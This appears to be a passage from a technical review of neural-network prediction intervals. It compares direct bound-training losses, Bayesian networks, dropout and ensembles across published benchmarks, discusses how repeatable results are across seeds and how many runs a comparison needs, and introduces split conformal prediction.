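One remedy is to average many networks. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) calls an algorithm stable if changing the seed rarely moves its prediction at any test input by more than a chosen amount. It shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, can make any algorithm with bounded predictions stable. Averaging five networks cuts the standard deviation due to the seed by a factor of about 2.2. Averaging does not remove the variation due to the original training sample, and stable intervals can still have the wrong coverage.

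### Five direct losses, hundreds of runs each

In 2019, Kabir and colleagues compared five direct losses by training networks to forecast British wind power and electricity demand five minutes ahead from the four latest readings and the time of day. For each dataset and nominal level, they trained 500 networks with each of the four older losses and 1,000 with the loss they proposed, which adds a penalty for the average distance by which observations miss their intervals.

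The table shows wind power results at a nominal level of 95%. Widths and miss distances are percentages of the range of y. The interval scores are estimates calculated here from the reported averages.

| Loss | Runs that converged | Mean coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Mean width | Mean miss distance | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | 91.7% | 95.14% | 1.42 points | 5.42 | 1.23 | 7.8 |
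| Can Wan's interval-score loss | about 99% | 95.11% | 0.33 | 7.74 | 0.41 | 8.5 |
| Penalty for distance from the midpoint | 99.2% | 95.21% | 1.42 | 9.02 | 1.09 | 11.1 |
| Penalty for misses when coverage is low | 96.2% | 94.15% | 3.42 | 5.23 | 0.89 | 7.3 |
| Kabir and colleagues' loss | 99.8% | 95.09% | 0.11 | 7.40 | 0.53 | 8.4 |

LUBE and the new loss give nearly identical average coverage, but the coverage of any single trained network can differ from that average. If coverage is normally distributed, about one in six usable LUBE networks covers less than 93.7%. With the new loss, nearly all networks fall between 94.9% and 95.3%. The new loss keeps coverage close to the target because it heavily penalises deviations in either direction, whereas LUBE's penalty drops to zero once coverage reaches the target.

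A loss can give more repeatable coverage without giving better intervals. The new loss's coverage was more consistent, but its intervals were 37% wider than LUBE's. Its misses were also smaller, but on wind power not by enough to make up for the extra width, so LUBE has the better estimated interval score there. On electricity demand the new loss has the better score, at about 2.9 compared with 3.1 for LUBE.

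The LUBE convergence rate comes from an earlier paper by Khosravi and colleagues, not from these 500 runs. In that paper, training failed about once in 12 attempts. Kabir and colleagues add that 5.2% of converged runs gave intervals that were much too wide or too narrow. Together, these figures mean that about 13% of LUBE runs failed (1 − 0.917 × 0.948). The averages in the table include only networks with usable intervals.

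These numbers may not carry over to current direct methods. Kabir and colleagues trained with simulated annealing instead of gradient descent, and they had seven years of readings. They also don't mention resampling the training data, so the standard deviations seem to reflect only the initial weights and the random moves of the annealing. A network trained on the 308 rows of yacht data would probably vary much more from run to run.

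Brettin and Zanna used gradient descent to train each of their quantile networks from 100 different sets of initial weights. On one artificial dataset, about 20% of the runs without a crossing penalty produced some crossed quantiles, compared with 2% of the runs with it. Someone who trained only one network without the penalty could easily have concluded that crossing was not a problem.

### Bayesian methods on 50 training samples

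Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, varied the training sample as well as the seed. They used one artificial dataset and four real ones: energy use in buildings, concrete strength, yacht resistance and a simulated robot arm (kin8nm). They set aside 30% of each dataset as a fixed test set, then drew 50 random training samples at each size from 30 to 500 observations, or up to the largest size the dataset allowed.

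The study trained six methods on every sample: a single mean-variance network, dropout, Bayes by Backprop, a deep ensemble, stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) and a conformal method, which sets interval widths from held-out errors. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. None of the six trains a network to output interval bounds directly, so the study cannot show whether direct intervals are more or less repeatable than Bayesian ones.

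With 500 training observations from the artificial dataset, the nominal 90% intervals had a mean coverage of 84% for dropout, 77% for Bayes by Backprop and 56% for ensembles. The standard deviations over the 50 samples were only 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points, so chance variation in training cannot explain the shortfalls.

With 30 observations, SWAG had a mean coverage of 92%, closer to the target than any of the other Bayesian methods or the ensemble. But the standard deviation of its coverage was 15 points, and its intervals were on average 12 times as wide as dropout's.

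The ensemble's coverage was probably low because its members predicted almost no noise. With 500 observations, the intervals from single mean-variance networks covered only 4% of the test set. When such networks are combined, the width of the ensemble's intervals comes almost entirely from disagreement between members, which shrinks as data accumulate. From 30 to 500 observations, the ensemble's intervals narrowed by about a third and its coverage fell from 60% to 56%. The result is therefore evidence against ensembles whose members overfit the noise, not against ensembles in general.

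### Rankings that reverse

To compare methods, Zhan and colleagues fit a hierarchical model to the scores. It describes the score of method m on training sample i as

score = μ(m) + γ(i) + error

Here μ(m) is the method's average score, and γ(i) is the effect of a sample being easy or hard for every method. The error has a different standard deviation for each method. Fitting the model gives a posterior probability that one method's average is better than another's. The table shows the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than the ensemble, so a value near 0 favours the ensemble.

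| Training observations | Artificial | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

The better method depended on the dataset, with dropout preferable on kin8nm and the ensemble on the yacht data. On the energy data, the better method changed between 100 and 200 observations. Coverage also varied by dataset. At the largest training size, the ensemble covered 89% on the yacht data, compared with 76% for dropout, but on the concrete data it covered 39%, compared with 59%.

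The ranking also depends on the score. Zhan and colleagues ranked the methods by CRPS and by interval score on each training sample, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median τ was 0.58 with 30 observations and about 0.75 with 500. At 0.75, the two scores still order about one in eight pairs of methods differently.

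A probability of 1.00 in the table does not mean that dropout wins every time. It concerns the average over many training samples, and a new experiment might use only one. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference:

minimum detectable difference = z × √(Var(μ(A) − μ(B)) + σ(A)² + σ(B)²)

The variance term is the remaining uncertainty about the two averages, and the σ's are the methods' standard deviations between runs. z is 0.84 for an 80% chance that the better method comes out ahead. The paper's appendix gives 1.28, the value for 90%, but its results fit 0.84. With 50 observations from the artificial dataset, the minimum detectable difference in CRPS is 0.021, while the actual gap was 0.015. Dropout almost certainly has the better average there, but it would win a new single-sample comparison only 72% of the time. Zhan and colleagues conclude that reaching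 80% takes at least 200 training observations. The 80% standard is lenient, since two equally good methods would each win half the time.

The results probably look more repeatable than they are, for two reasons. First, the training samples all come from the same pool, so they overlap. Two samples of 500 observations from a pool of 840 share about 60% of their data. For a simple average, this overlap would reduce the variance between samples to about 40% of what fresh samples would give. Second, the test set never changes. The yacht test set has 93 observations, so if the true coverage were 90%, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and retraining on 50 different training samples would not reduce it.

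### Variation from tuning

All the methods in Zhan and colleagues' experiment used settings fixed in advance. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* shows how much coverage can differ between settings that all look good. For each method, the paper tested 12 random configurations of layer sizes, learning rate and other settings, and retrained up to five of the best. The table gives the median coverage of the 95% intervals from those single networks, with the range in brackets.

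| Dataset | Variational BNN | Ensemble member | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated steady loading | 90% (68–100%) | 51% (1–98%) | 94% (70–100%) |
| Simulated cyclic loading | 97% (95–99%) | 67% (55–77%) | 97% (94–100%) |
| Baskarp sand | 90% (82–96%) | 53% (26–65%) | 94% (87–99%) |
| Ottawa sand | 97% (95–100%) | 94% (74–97%) | 100% (99–100%) |

Every network in the table had a good validation score, so a researcher could reasonably have chosen any of them. On the first dataset, the coverage of individual ensemble members ranged from 1% to 98%. The variational networks varied less than the ensemble members on all four datasets. However, each configuration was trained only once, with a fixed seed, so the ranges don't separate the effect of the settings from chance variation between runs.

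When the researchers doubled the number of BNN configurations they tried on the first dataset to 24, the best validation score improved, but accuracy on the test set did not, and coverage fell. The more configurations a search tries, the more likely it is that the best score is partly due to chance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose coverage varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, and two methods' average coverage differs by δ. For a standard test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each method needs about

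2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

independent runs. If σ is 2 percentage points and δ is 1 point, that is 63 runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Five runs per method, a common number in practice, can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points, and 20 runs can detect about 1.8 points.

Large gaps take far fewer runs to detect. In Zhan and colleagues' artificial data with 500 observations, dropout and Bayes by Backprop were almost 8 points apart, and one or two runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 30 observations, dropout and the ensemble were 0.6 points apart, with standard deviations of 8.4 and 5.2 points. Detecting that difference would take more than 2,000 runs per method.

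The calculation requires an estimate of σ, which takes several runs. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) retrained every model in its main comparison once, with a new seed and the same data. Overall patterns of coverage were similar, but one type of model had notably different coverage on one of the four systems. A second run can show that results vary, but it gives almost no information about how much. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ from two runs extends from about half to 32 times the estimate. With ten runs, it extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

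### Pairing the runs

Training both methods on the same splits reduces the number of runs needed. A split that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, so the difference between their results varies less than it would on separate splits. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The example with 63 runs would need 32 paired runs at a correlation of 0.5, and 13 at a correlation of 0.8.

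The same applies to test observations. Brettin and Zanna compared their quantile network with a mean-variance network at 1,501 weather stations, each with 1,107 to 1,827 test days. The quantile network had the better average CRPS at 56% of the stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19 stations. Their test compared averages over separate random resamples of the days. Comparing the two networks day by day would have cancelled much of the variation between easy and hard days and might have detected smaller differences.

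Correlation does harm when it links repeated runs of one method. If all k runs share a training set, test set or choice of settings, their results are correlated, and Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of their average as

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only about three independent ones (1/0.3). In the experiments, 100 training runs that differed only in their initial weights were equivalent to two fully independent runs at best. Resampling the data as well as changing the seeds raised this to between two and 100. So 63 runs on one data split would not be enough to support a general claim about two methods.

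### A difference large enough to matter

With enough runs, a test can detect a difference too small to affect anyone's choice of method. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how often method A beats method B in paired runs. They call A better if the estimate is clearly above 50% and the data are compatible with a true rate above 75%.

In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs wrongly identified one method as better about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement reduced false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements. The paired criterion had about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of real improvements.

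Zhan and colleagues also base their minimum detectable difference on the winning rate, but use 80% instead of 75%. If results are normal and independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 75% rate corresponds to an average gap of 1.9 points. The 1-point difference that takes 63 runs to detect gives a rate of only 64%. For coverage, a win must mean being closer to the nominal level, since higher coverage is not always better. The interval score avoids this complication.

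### Keeping the best restart

Researchers often train several networks from different starting weights and report the best. Suppose a method's 95% intervals average 93% coverage, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A single network has about a 24% chance of landing within a point of 95%. If the researcher trains five and reports the one closest to the target, the chance rises to 75%, and with 20 it exceeds 99%. The selected network may really have good coverage if the test set is large, but it is a mistake to present that coverage as typical of the method.

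Scores have the same problem. If two methods are equally good, the best of five runs of one will beat an average run of the other by 1.2 standard deviations, and the best of 20 will beat it by 1.9. Choosing the network on validation data and scoring it on separate test data removes the bias from selecting on test results. The score then measures a procedure that trains 20 networks and keeps one, so a fair comparison gives the rival 20 attempts too. Yao and colleagues met this condition in their comparison with HMC by giving every method 20 random starts.

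Restarts can also distort tuning. Kabir and colleagues chose the size of each network by training four networks at each of 11 sizes and taking the size with the best single result. If the sizes perform about equally well, this mostly picks the size that had the luckiest of the 44 runs. Averaging the four results at each size would be less sensitive to luck.

### Leaving out failed runs

Excluding failed runs makes an unreliable method look consistent. If the 13% of LUBE runs that failed had all produced intervals of zero width, with zero coverage, mean coverage over all runs would be 83% instead of 95%, and the standard deviation would be 32 percentage points instead of 1.4. A 13% failure rate would also leave about half of all five-network ensembles with at least one failed network.

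Zhan and colleagues also left failed runs out of their averages. They counted a run as failed if the loss became undefined or the run saved fewer than two sets of weights. SWAG converged on only 58% of the artificial training samples with 30 observations, and on 76% to 88% of the real ones. Its published scores therefore cover only those samples, which may be easier than average, while most of the other methods' scores cover all 50 samples.

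Failed runs can arguably be left out of the average if a user could recognise the failure without the test data. For example, a user who sees the loss become undefined will retrain, which at LUBE's failure rate takes only 15% more attempts on average. A network whose intervals look plausible but have 80% coverage should stay in the average, because the user would not know to retrain it.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

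1. Before looking at any test results, write down the tuning budget, the number of restarts and the definition of a failed run. Both methods should get the same budget, and the definition should use only training and validation data.
2. Draw about 20 random splits into training, validation and test data, and give both methods the same splits. Change every seed from one split to the next.
3. On a few of the splits, train each method several times with different seeds. The spread within a split measures the effect of the seed, and any extra spread between splits comes from the data.
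4. Record coverage, mean width and interval score for every run. If a run fails, retrain with the next seed and count the failure.
5. For each measure, report the average paired difference, its standard deviation and the share of splits on which each method wins. Also report the failure rate and the worst run.
6. Use the standard deviation of the paired differences to calculate the smallest difference the experiment could have detected. A difference below that size is inconclusive, which is not the same as showing that the methods are equally good.

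Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to create the splits by bootstrapping, which means drawing the training set with replacement and testing on the observations left out. This needs care with Bayesian networks because the training set then contains duplicates, and each copy counts as new evidence in the posterior. For a simple average, the real variance of the model error is about twice the posterior variance. Drawing without replacement avoids this problem, although the training sets still overlap.

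Ideally, tuning would start afresh on every split, but this often takes too long. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with separate tuning and 21 hours with settings from a single search. The faster method still gave much better estimates than changing only the initial weights, provided that the data split and all the seeds changed between repetitions.

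## What published comparisons between Bayesian and direct intervals show

A fair test would train a well-sampled BNN and a direct interval method on the same data splits with the same tuning budget, then compare their interval scores. The best-known comparisons do not meet this standard. Most replace the BNN with something easier to train, such as Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble or a Gaussian process, and they usually report coverage and width without the interval score.

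### Two verdicts from 2011

The first evidence for direct training came from the paper that introduced LUBE, *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) tested the method on ten regression problems and concluded that it was simpler, faster and more reliable than three older techniques. Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, identify the three as a Bayesian method, the bootstrap and the delta method. The bootstrap trains networks on random resamples of the data. The delta method treats the trained network as roughly linear in its weights, so that the interval formula from linear regression applies.

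Six months later, the same team evaluated the Bayesian method much more favorably. *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2011) compared the delta, Bayesian, bootstrap and mean-variance methods on 12 artificial and real problems. The delta and Bayesian methods were best for interval quality and repeatability. The bootstrap and mean-variance methods needed the least computation, and their interval widths responded best to differences in data uncertainty.

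The two verdicts are compatible. The review did not include LUBE, so the Bayesian method could be among the most repeatable of the four methods reviewed and still be less reliable than LUBE. But later figures from Kabir and colleagues put LUBE's failure rate at about 13% of runs, which weakens the claim that it is more reliable. LUBE also trains on the coverage-width criterion, so any ranking by that criterion favours it.

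Neither paper provides much evidence about current BNNs, because a "Bayesian" interval in that period usually came from MacKay's normal approximation to the posterior of a small network. Like the delta method, this approximation treats the network as nearly linear around its best weights, which may be why both methods did well. The review also combined intervals from several methods, using a genetic algorithm to choose the combination that minimized an interval-based loss. The combined intervals were much better than those of any single method, so even the best of the four left a lot of room for improvement.

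A few older studies did sample from the posterior. In 1996, Ungar and colleagues compared a form of HMC with the delta method on two artificial problems, and doubted that the extra accuracy justified the extra computation. A hydrology study by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues is more relevant, because it compared a network sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo with the bootstrap and a version of LUBE. According to a summary by Barry-Straume and colleagues, the sampled network and LUBE performed comparably, and their uncertainty estimates varied less than the bootstrap's. The sampled network's predictions tended to be too low and LUBE's too high. The summary covers errors and variability but not coverage, so it suggests that the two were similarly accurate but doesn't show which gave better intervals.

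### A deep ensemble as the rival

The 2018 benchmark by Pearce and colleagues is the best-known evidence for direct training. It compares 95% prediction intervals from two ensembles of five networks each on ten standard datasets. One ensemble is trained with the QD loss, and the other is a deep ensemble of mean-variance networks. The benchmark uses 20 random splits for most datasets, but five for the protein data and one for the song-year data.

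The table gives widths in standard deviations of y. The last column estimates how wide the deep ensemble's intervals would be if they were all multiplied by a single factor to match the QD ensemble's coverage. This estimate assumes normal errors.

| Dataset | Coverage, deep ensemble | Coverage, QD | Width, deep ensemble | Width, QD | Deep ensemble's width at QD's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
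| Boston housing | 89% | 92% | 0.87 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Concrete | 92% | 94% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Kin8nm | 97% | 96% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Naval | 99% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Power plant | 96% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Protein | 96% | 95% | 2.69 | 2.27 | 2.57 |
| Wine | 90% | 92% | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
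| Song year | 96% | 96% | 2.91 | 2.48 | 2.91 |

Pearce and colleagues report that the QD intervals were 11.6% narrower on average across eight datasets. Without the yacht data, where they were 43% narrower, the average is about 7%. The eight datasets exclude Boston and concrete, where the QD intervals were wider but had better coverage. Both methods had coverage below 95% on Boston, concrete and wine.

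Much of the remaining difference in width arises because the deep ensemble often covered more than 95%, which made its intervals wider. At equal coverage, the QD intervals are clearly narrower on four datasets (protein, wine, yacht and song year), clearly wider on three (Boston, energy and kin8nm) and about the same on the other three. The average reduction in width over all ten falls to 2% or 3%. This is a rough estimate, because the published coverages are rounded to whole percentages and real errors are not exactly normal.

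The methods were also tuned unequally. Pearce and colleagues adjusted the weight of the coverage penalty for four of the datasets, and they describe this weight as a convenient way to control coverage. They made sure the deep ensemble matched its published errors and log-likelihoods, but did not tune it for 95% coverage. Rescaling the ensemble's intervals on held-out data would have been a comparable adjustment.

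On the yacht data, the midpoints of the QD intervals had a typical error of 1.00, compared with 1.36 for the deep ensemble's predictions, so at least part of the 43% comes from more accurate predictions. On the other nine datasets, the deep ensemble's predictions were at least as accurate as the QD midpoints.

Whether the QD ensemble or the deep ensemble did better depended on the score. The QD ensemble did better on nine of the ten datasets when the score was its own training loss. When Pearce and colleagues converted its intervals into normal distributions, the deep ensemble had the better log-likelihood on eight. They point out that this conversion is unfair to QD, whose main advantage is that it assumes no distribution. The paper does not report the interval score, which would have been fair to both methods.

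These results do not by themselves show that direct training produces better intervals than BNNs, because they compare it with a deep ensemble. Pearce and colleagues chose the ensemble because it had the best published log-likelihoods on these datasets, but a method can have a better log-likelihood than another and still produce worse intervals. The earlier BNN results also came from approximations such as dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, so they don't show how direct training would compare with a well-sampled posterior like the one in Izmailov and colleagues' HMC tests.

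Loss functions for direct intervals have also improved since 2018. Morales and Sheppard tested theirs on an artificial dataset, eight benchmarks and a crop-yield problem. They report that it kept the nominal coverage while producing significantly narrower intervals than three other neural-network methods.

### Dropout and quantile regression before and after calibration

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) compared Bayesian, ensemble and direct methods on ten datasets, with 50 random splits each and a target coverage of 90%. It used Gaussian processes to represent the Bayesian methods and left out BNNs because their results depend on too many choices of prior and approximation. It included two dropout networks, which it classed as ensembles. If dropout counts as variational inference, as Gal and Ghahramani argue, the study compares approximate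 BNNs with networks trained to output intervals directly.

One dropout network's intervals were based only on the variation between 50 predictions. The other network also had an output for the noise variance. The direct method was quantile regression. All the networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units.

Leaving out the noise was by far the most harmful choice. Dropout's coverage over the ten datasets averaged 62% without the variance output and 94% with it. On the power-plant data, coverage without the variance output was only 35%.

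Dewolf and colleagues then set aside half the training data for conformal calibration, which adjusts the interval widths using held-out observations. The table compares quantile regression with the dropout network that models noise, listing the datasets from smallest to largest. The widths after calibration are in standard deviations of y.

| Dataset | Observations | Coverage before, quantile | Coverage before, dropout | Width after, quantile | Width after, dropout |
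|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City traffic | 135 | 80.7% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 2.60 |
| Property prices | 372 | 95.0% | 97.4% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 91.4% | 94.2% | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Crime rates | 1,994 | 85.7% | 92.5% | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| School achievement | 2,161 | 83.8% | 88.4% | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| Simulated robot arm | 8,192 | 90.8% | 95.1% | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 91.9% | 93.9% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
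| Ship propulsion | 11,934 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Facebook comments | 40,949 | 91.6% | 96.9% | 0.29 | Out of range |
| Blog comments | 52,397 | 89.8% | 96.5% | 0.27 | Out of range |

Before calibration, quantile regression's coverage averaged exactly 90% but ranged from 81% to almost 100% across datasets. It fell below the target on four datasets, compared with two for dropout. Dewolf and colleagues conclude that, without calibration, the methods built on a probabilistic model had the best coverage.

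The quantile networks may have been trained to produce intervals that were too narrow. Dewolf and colleagues used a "softening factor" of 2, which makes the network learn the 10th and 90th percentiles. Calibration is then meant to widen the resulting 80% interval. If the uncalibrated results come from networks with the same setting, coverage of 81% to 86% on three datasets is not surprising.

After calibration, every method had between 89% and 91.3% coverage on every dataset, except that one Gaussian process had 86% on ship propulsion. Coverage was therefore similar enough to compare the methods by interval width. Dropout had narrower intervals than quantile regression on the five smallest datasets, but wider ones on four of the five largest.

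Some of these differences are small, such as 1% on school achievement and 2% on the power plant, while others are larger, such as 17% on property prices. The tuning was also slightly unequal, because the dropout method's rate was tuned over ten values while the quantile network's dropout rate was fixed at 10%. The validation set held 5% of the training data. For city traffic, the smallest dataset, that was about five observations, too few to tune reliably.

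Accurate predictions mattered more than the choice between dropout and quantile regression. A calibrated random forest used the same interval width for every input, yet its intervals were narrower than those of every calibrated network on seven of the ten datasets.

Calibration also left less data for training. On the robot arm data, quantile regression already had 91% coverage before calibration, with a width of 0.86. The calibrated version trained on half as many observations, and its intervals were 26% wider. When Dewolf and colleagues trained on three quarters of the data instead of half, intervals across the study were 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage.

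### Very skewed data and very small samples

The Facebook and blog data are comment counts, and a few posts get a very large number of comments. On both datasets, dropout with a variance output and the deep ensemble had 96% to 97% coverage, but their average widths were about a hundred times those of other methods. Before calibration, quantile regression had 92% coverage on the Facebook data with a width of 0.39. An interval that ignores the inputs and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of y would be 0.86 wide.

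The normal noise model is the likely cause. Its loss squares each error, so a few extreme counts can push the predicted variance very high, whereas a quantile depends on how many observations lie above it, not how far above. When Dewolf and colleagues removed the most extreme observations, the average widths fell sharply. They also tried predicting the logarithm of the counts, which greatly improved accuracy but not the intervals.

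They also suggest, more charitably, that extremely wide intervals may be reasonable for outliers, because a model has almost no information about how outliers are distributed. Mean width cannot show whether this is right, because a few enormous intervals can dominate the average even if the rest are sensible.

This advantage comes from the noise model, not from direct training in general. The deep ensemble, which is not Bayesian, failed in the same way. A BNN with a skewed likelihood might have avoided the problem, but the study did not include one.

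The exact Gaussian process suggests what accurate Bayesian inference can achieve on small datasets. On the 372 property prices, before calibration, its intervals had 93% coverage and a width of 0.54, while those from quantile regression had 95% coverage and a width of 0.69. On the 135 traffic observations, the Gaussian process had 87% coverage and quantile regression had 81%. When Dewolf and colleagues halved the training data, the results changed least for Gaussian processes, dropout with a variance output, and deep ensembles.

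Exact inference did not help when the model suited the data poorly. On the robot arm dataset, the Gaussian process, which used exact inference, explained 13% of the variance in y, while the networks trained on the full data explained more than 90%. Its intervals had 89% coverage, similar to those from quantile regression, but their width of 3.06 was more than three times as large.

### A 2026 test on jet engines

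Barry-Straume and colleagues predicted the gas temperature inside jet-engine turbines from three shaft speeds and two pressures. They trained and tuned on data from 122 engines and tested on six others. Splitting by engine is more realistic than splitting at random, because a maintenance team needs predictions for engines that weren't in the training data. They tuned every method with the same five-fold search over network sizes, learning rates and other settings.

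| Method, with the study's label | Coverage | Mean width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout ("Bayesian") | 96% | 70.6 °C | 9.1 °C |
| Ensemble of ten networks ("bootstrap") | 35% | 6.8 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Constant width from held-out errors ("delta") | 94% | 32.2 °C | 6.7 °C |
| Direct bounds ("LUBE") | 98% | 39.7 °C | 7.6 °C |
| Mean-variance network ("MVE") | 96% | 37.1 °C | 6.5 °C |

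Taken at face value, these results clearly favor direct training over dropout, because its intervals were 44% narrower and had higher coverage. Barry-Straume and colleagues prefer the mean-variance method overall because it scored best on the coverage-width criterion.

The network labelled "LUBE" trains on a loss that adds the mean width to 75 times the average distance by which observations miss their intervals, not on the coverage-width criterion. This loss is the interval score with a multiplier of 75 instead of the 40 used for 95% intervals. The multiplier is 2/α, so 75 corresponds to an α of 2.7%. The loss is therefore lowest for 97.3% intervals, which fits the measured coverage of 98%. In effect, the study tested quantile regression at a slightly higher level than intended.

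The ten networks in the "bootstrap" ensemble all train on the same data, so it is a deep ensemble of ordinary networks. Its typical error was about 7.4 °C, so a 95% interval should be about 29 °C wide. The reported width of 6.8 °C is far too small to include observation noise, although the method as described adds it. The 35% coverage is therefore weak evidence about ensembles.

The dropout result is also hard to interpret. The paper gives the dropout rate as 20% in one place and 4% in another, and this rate strongly affects the width of the intervals. The temperatures were also not rescaled before training, and rescaling them might have made the intervals much narrower. If 128 hidden units contributed equally to a prediction of 800 °C, dropping 4% of them at random would give the output a standard deviation of 14 °C, and so a 95% interval 57 °C wide before any noise is added.

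The study also reports results by flight phase. Dropout had only 53% coverage during takeoff and almost 100% during climb and cruise, while the direct bounds had more than 99% in every phase. These figures cannot come from the same intervals as the overall results. Dropout's overall width is 70.6 °C, but its width in individual phases is at most 63.5 °C. The constant-width method has 94% coverage overall but more than 99% in each phase. The takeoff result is a useful warning about dropout, but these inconsistencies make the 53% figure unreliable.

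The abstract mentions repeated train–test splits, but the procedure describes only one, and the paper reports no variation between runs. The test set is also small, with only six engines. Each engine supplies many readings, but errors within an engine are likely to be related, and one engine produced the largest errors for every method.

The simplest method, which uses a single width estimated from held-out errors, did surprisingly well. If errors are normal, widening its intervals from 94% to 98% coverage would make them 39.8 °C wide, almost exactly the width of the direct bounds. Learning separate bounds for each input therefore did not make the intervals noticeably narrower.

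### When each route should win

Direct training has the advantage when the noise is skewed and there is plenty of data, because collecting more data reduces a quantile network's errors but does not fix a wrong noise distribution in a BNN.

A calculation at a single input shows that the better interval depends on sample size. For the exponential noise used earlier, the normal model's 95% interval has an expected interval score of 6.0, where lower is better. An interval from the smallest to the largest training observation scores 5.5 with 20 observations and 6.8 with ten, so the normal model is better in the smaller sample even though it assumes the wrong shape for the noise.

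If the noise is normal, the interval from 20 observations scores 5.5, while the correct normal interval scores 4.7. Networks share information between neighbouring inputs, so these sample sizes can't be carried over directly to whole datasets, but the same trade-off applies.

Pearce and colleagues also measured widths in their test of single networks on 200 artificial observations. With exponential noise and gradient descent, the QD intervals were narrower than the mean-variance intervals (0.84 against 1.07) but had slightly lower coverage. When they trained both networks with a particle swarm, which searches for a low loss by moving many candidate sets of weights, the widths were almost equal (0.98 and 0.99) and the mean-variance network had better coverage (95% against 93%). The QD network's advantage on skewed noise therefore depended on the optimizer. The QD network also learned its bounds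 poorly where data were sparse.

A good posterior is an advantage when data are scarce, because the tails of a distribution are hard to learn from a few observations. At a single input, it takes 39 observations before even the range from the smallest to the largest contains 95% of new ones on average. If the noise is normal, the standard Bayesian interval with unknown mean and variance has 95% coverage from two observations onwards, although it is very wide at first. A prior can also add knowledge from outside the dataset, such as a physical limit on a temperature, and this knowledge matters most when there are few observations.

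A good posterior should also have an advantage on inputs unlike the training data, but random splits, which Pearce and colleagues and Dewolf and colleagues both used, barely test this. Only posteriors that widen correctly in gaps in the training data should have this advantage. These include posteriors from HMC or a suitable Gaussian process, but not those from shallow mean-field or dropout networks.

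Limited computing power at prediction time favours direct training. A single direct network gives both bounds in one pass, which Barry-Straume and colleagues see as an advantage for the small computers that control engines. Their dropout method needs 50 passes for each prediction, and a sampled BNN needs one for every set of weights it keeps. An ensemble of direct networks loses part of this advantage because it needs one pass per network.

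A BNN is more convenient when a user needs the whole distribution. Quan and colleagues, for example, wanted to simulate possible wind-power output for each hour to decide which power stations to run. With LUBE, they had to produce intervals at 19 nominal levels, from 5% to 95%, convert the bounds into points on a cumulative distribution, and fit a curve through them. A BNN would generate such simulations directly from its posterior predictive distribution. Simultaneous quantile regression removes much of this advantage.

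## Correcting coverage on held-out data

Both BNNs and networks trained to output bounds can miss their nominal coverage. Held-out observations can correct the average coverage of either, as they did in Dewolf and colleagues' comparison. The standard method is conformal prediction, which needs no assumptions about the model and few about the distribution of the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

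### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Set aside n observations, called the calibration set, and train the network on the rest.
2. Give each held-out observation a score that grows as the prediction gets worse. The simplest is the absolute error.
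3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, the interval contains every y whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 held-out points and a 95% target, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 11 days and the network predicts that a machine has 60 days left, the interval is 49 to 71 days.

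When the new observation's score is ranked with the 99 held-out scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95/100 probability of being at or below the 95th smallest held-out score.

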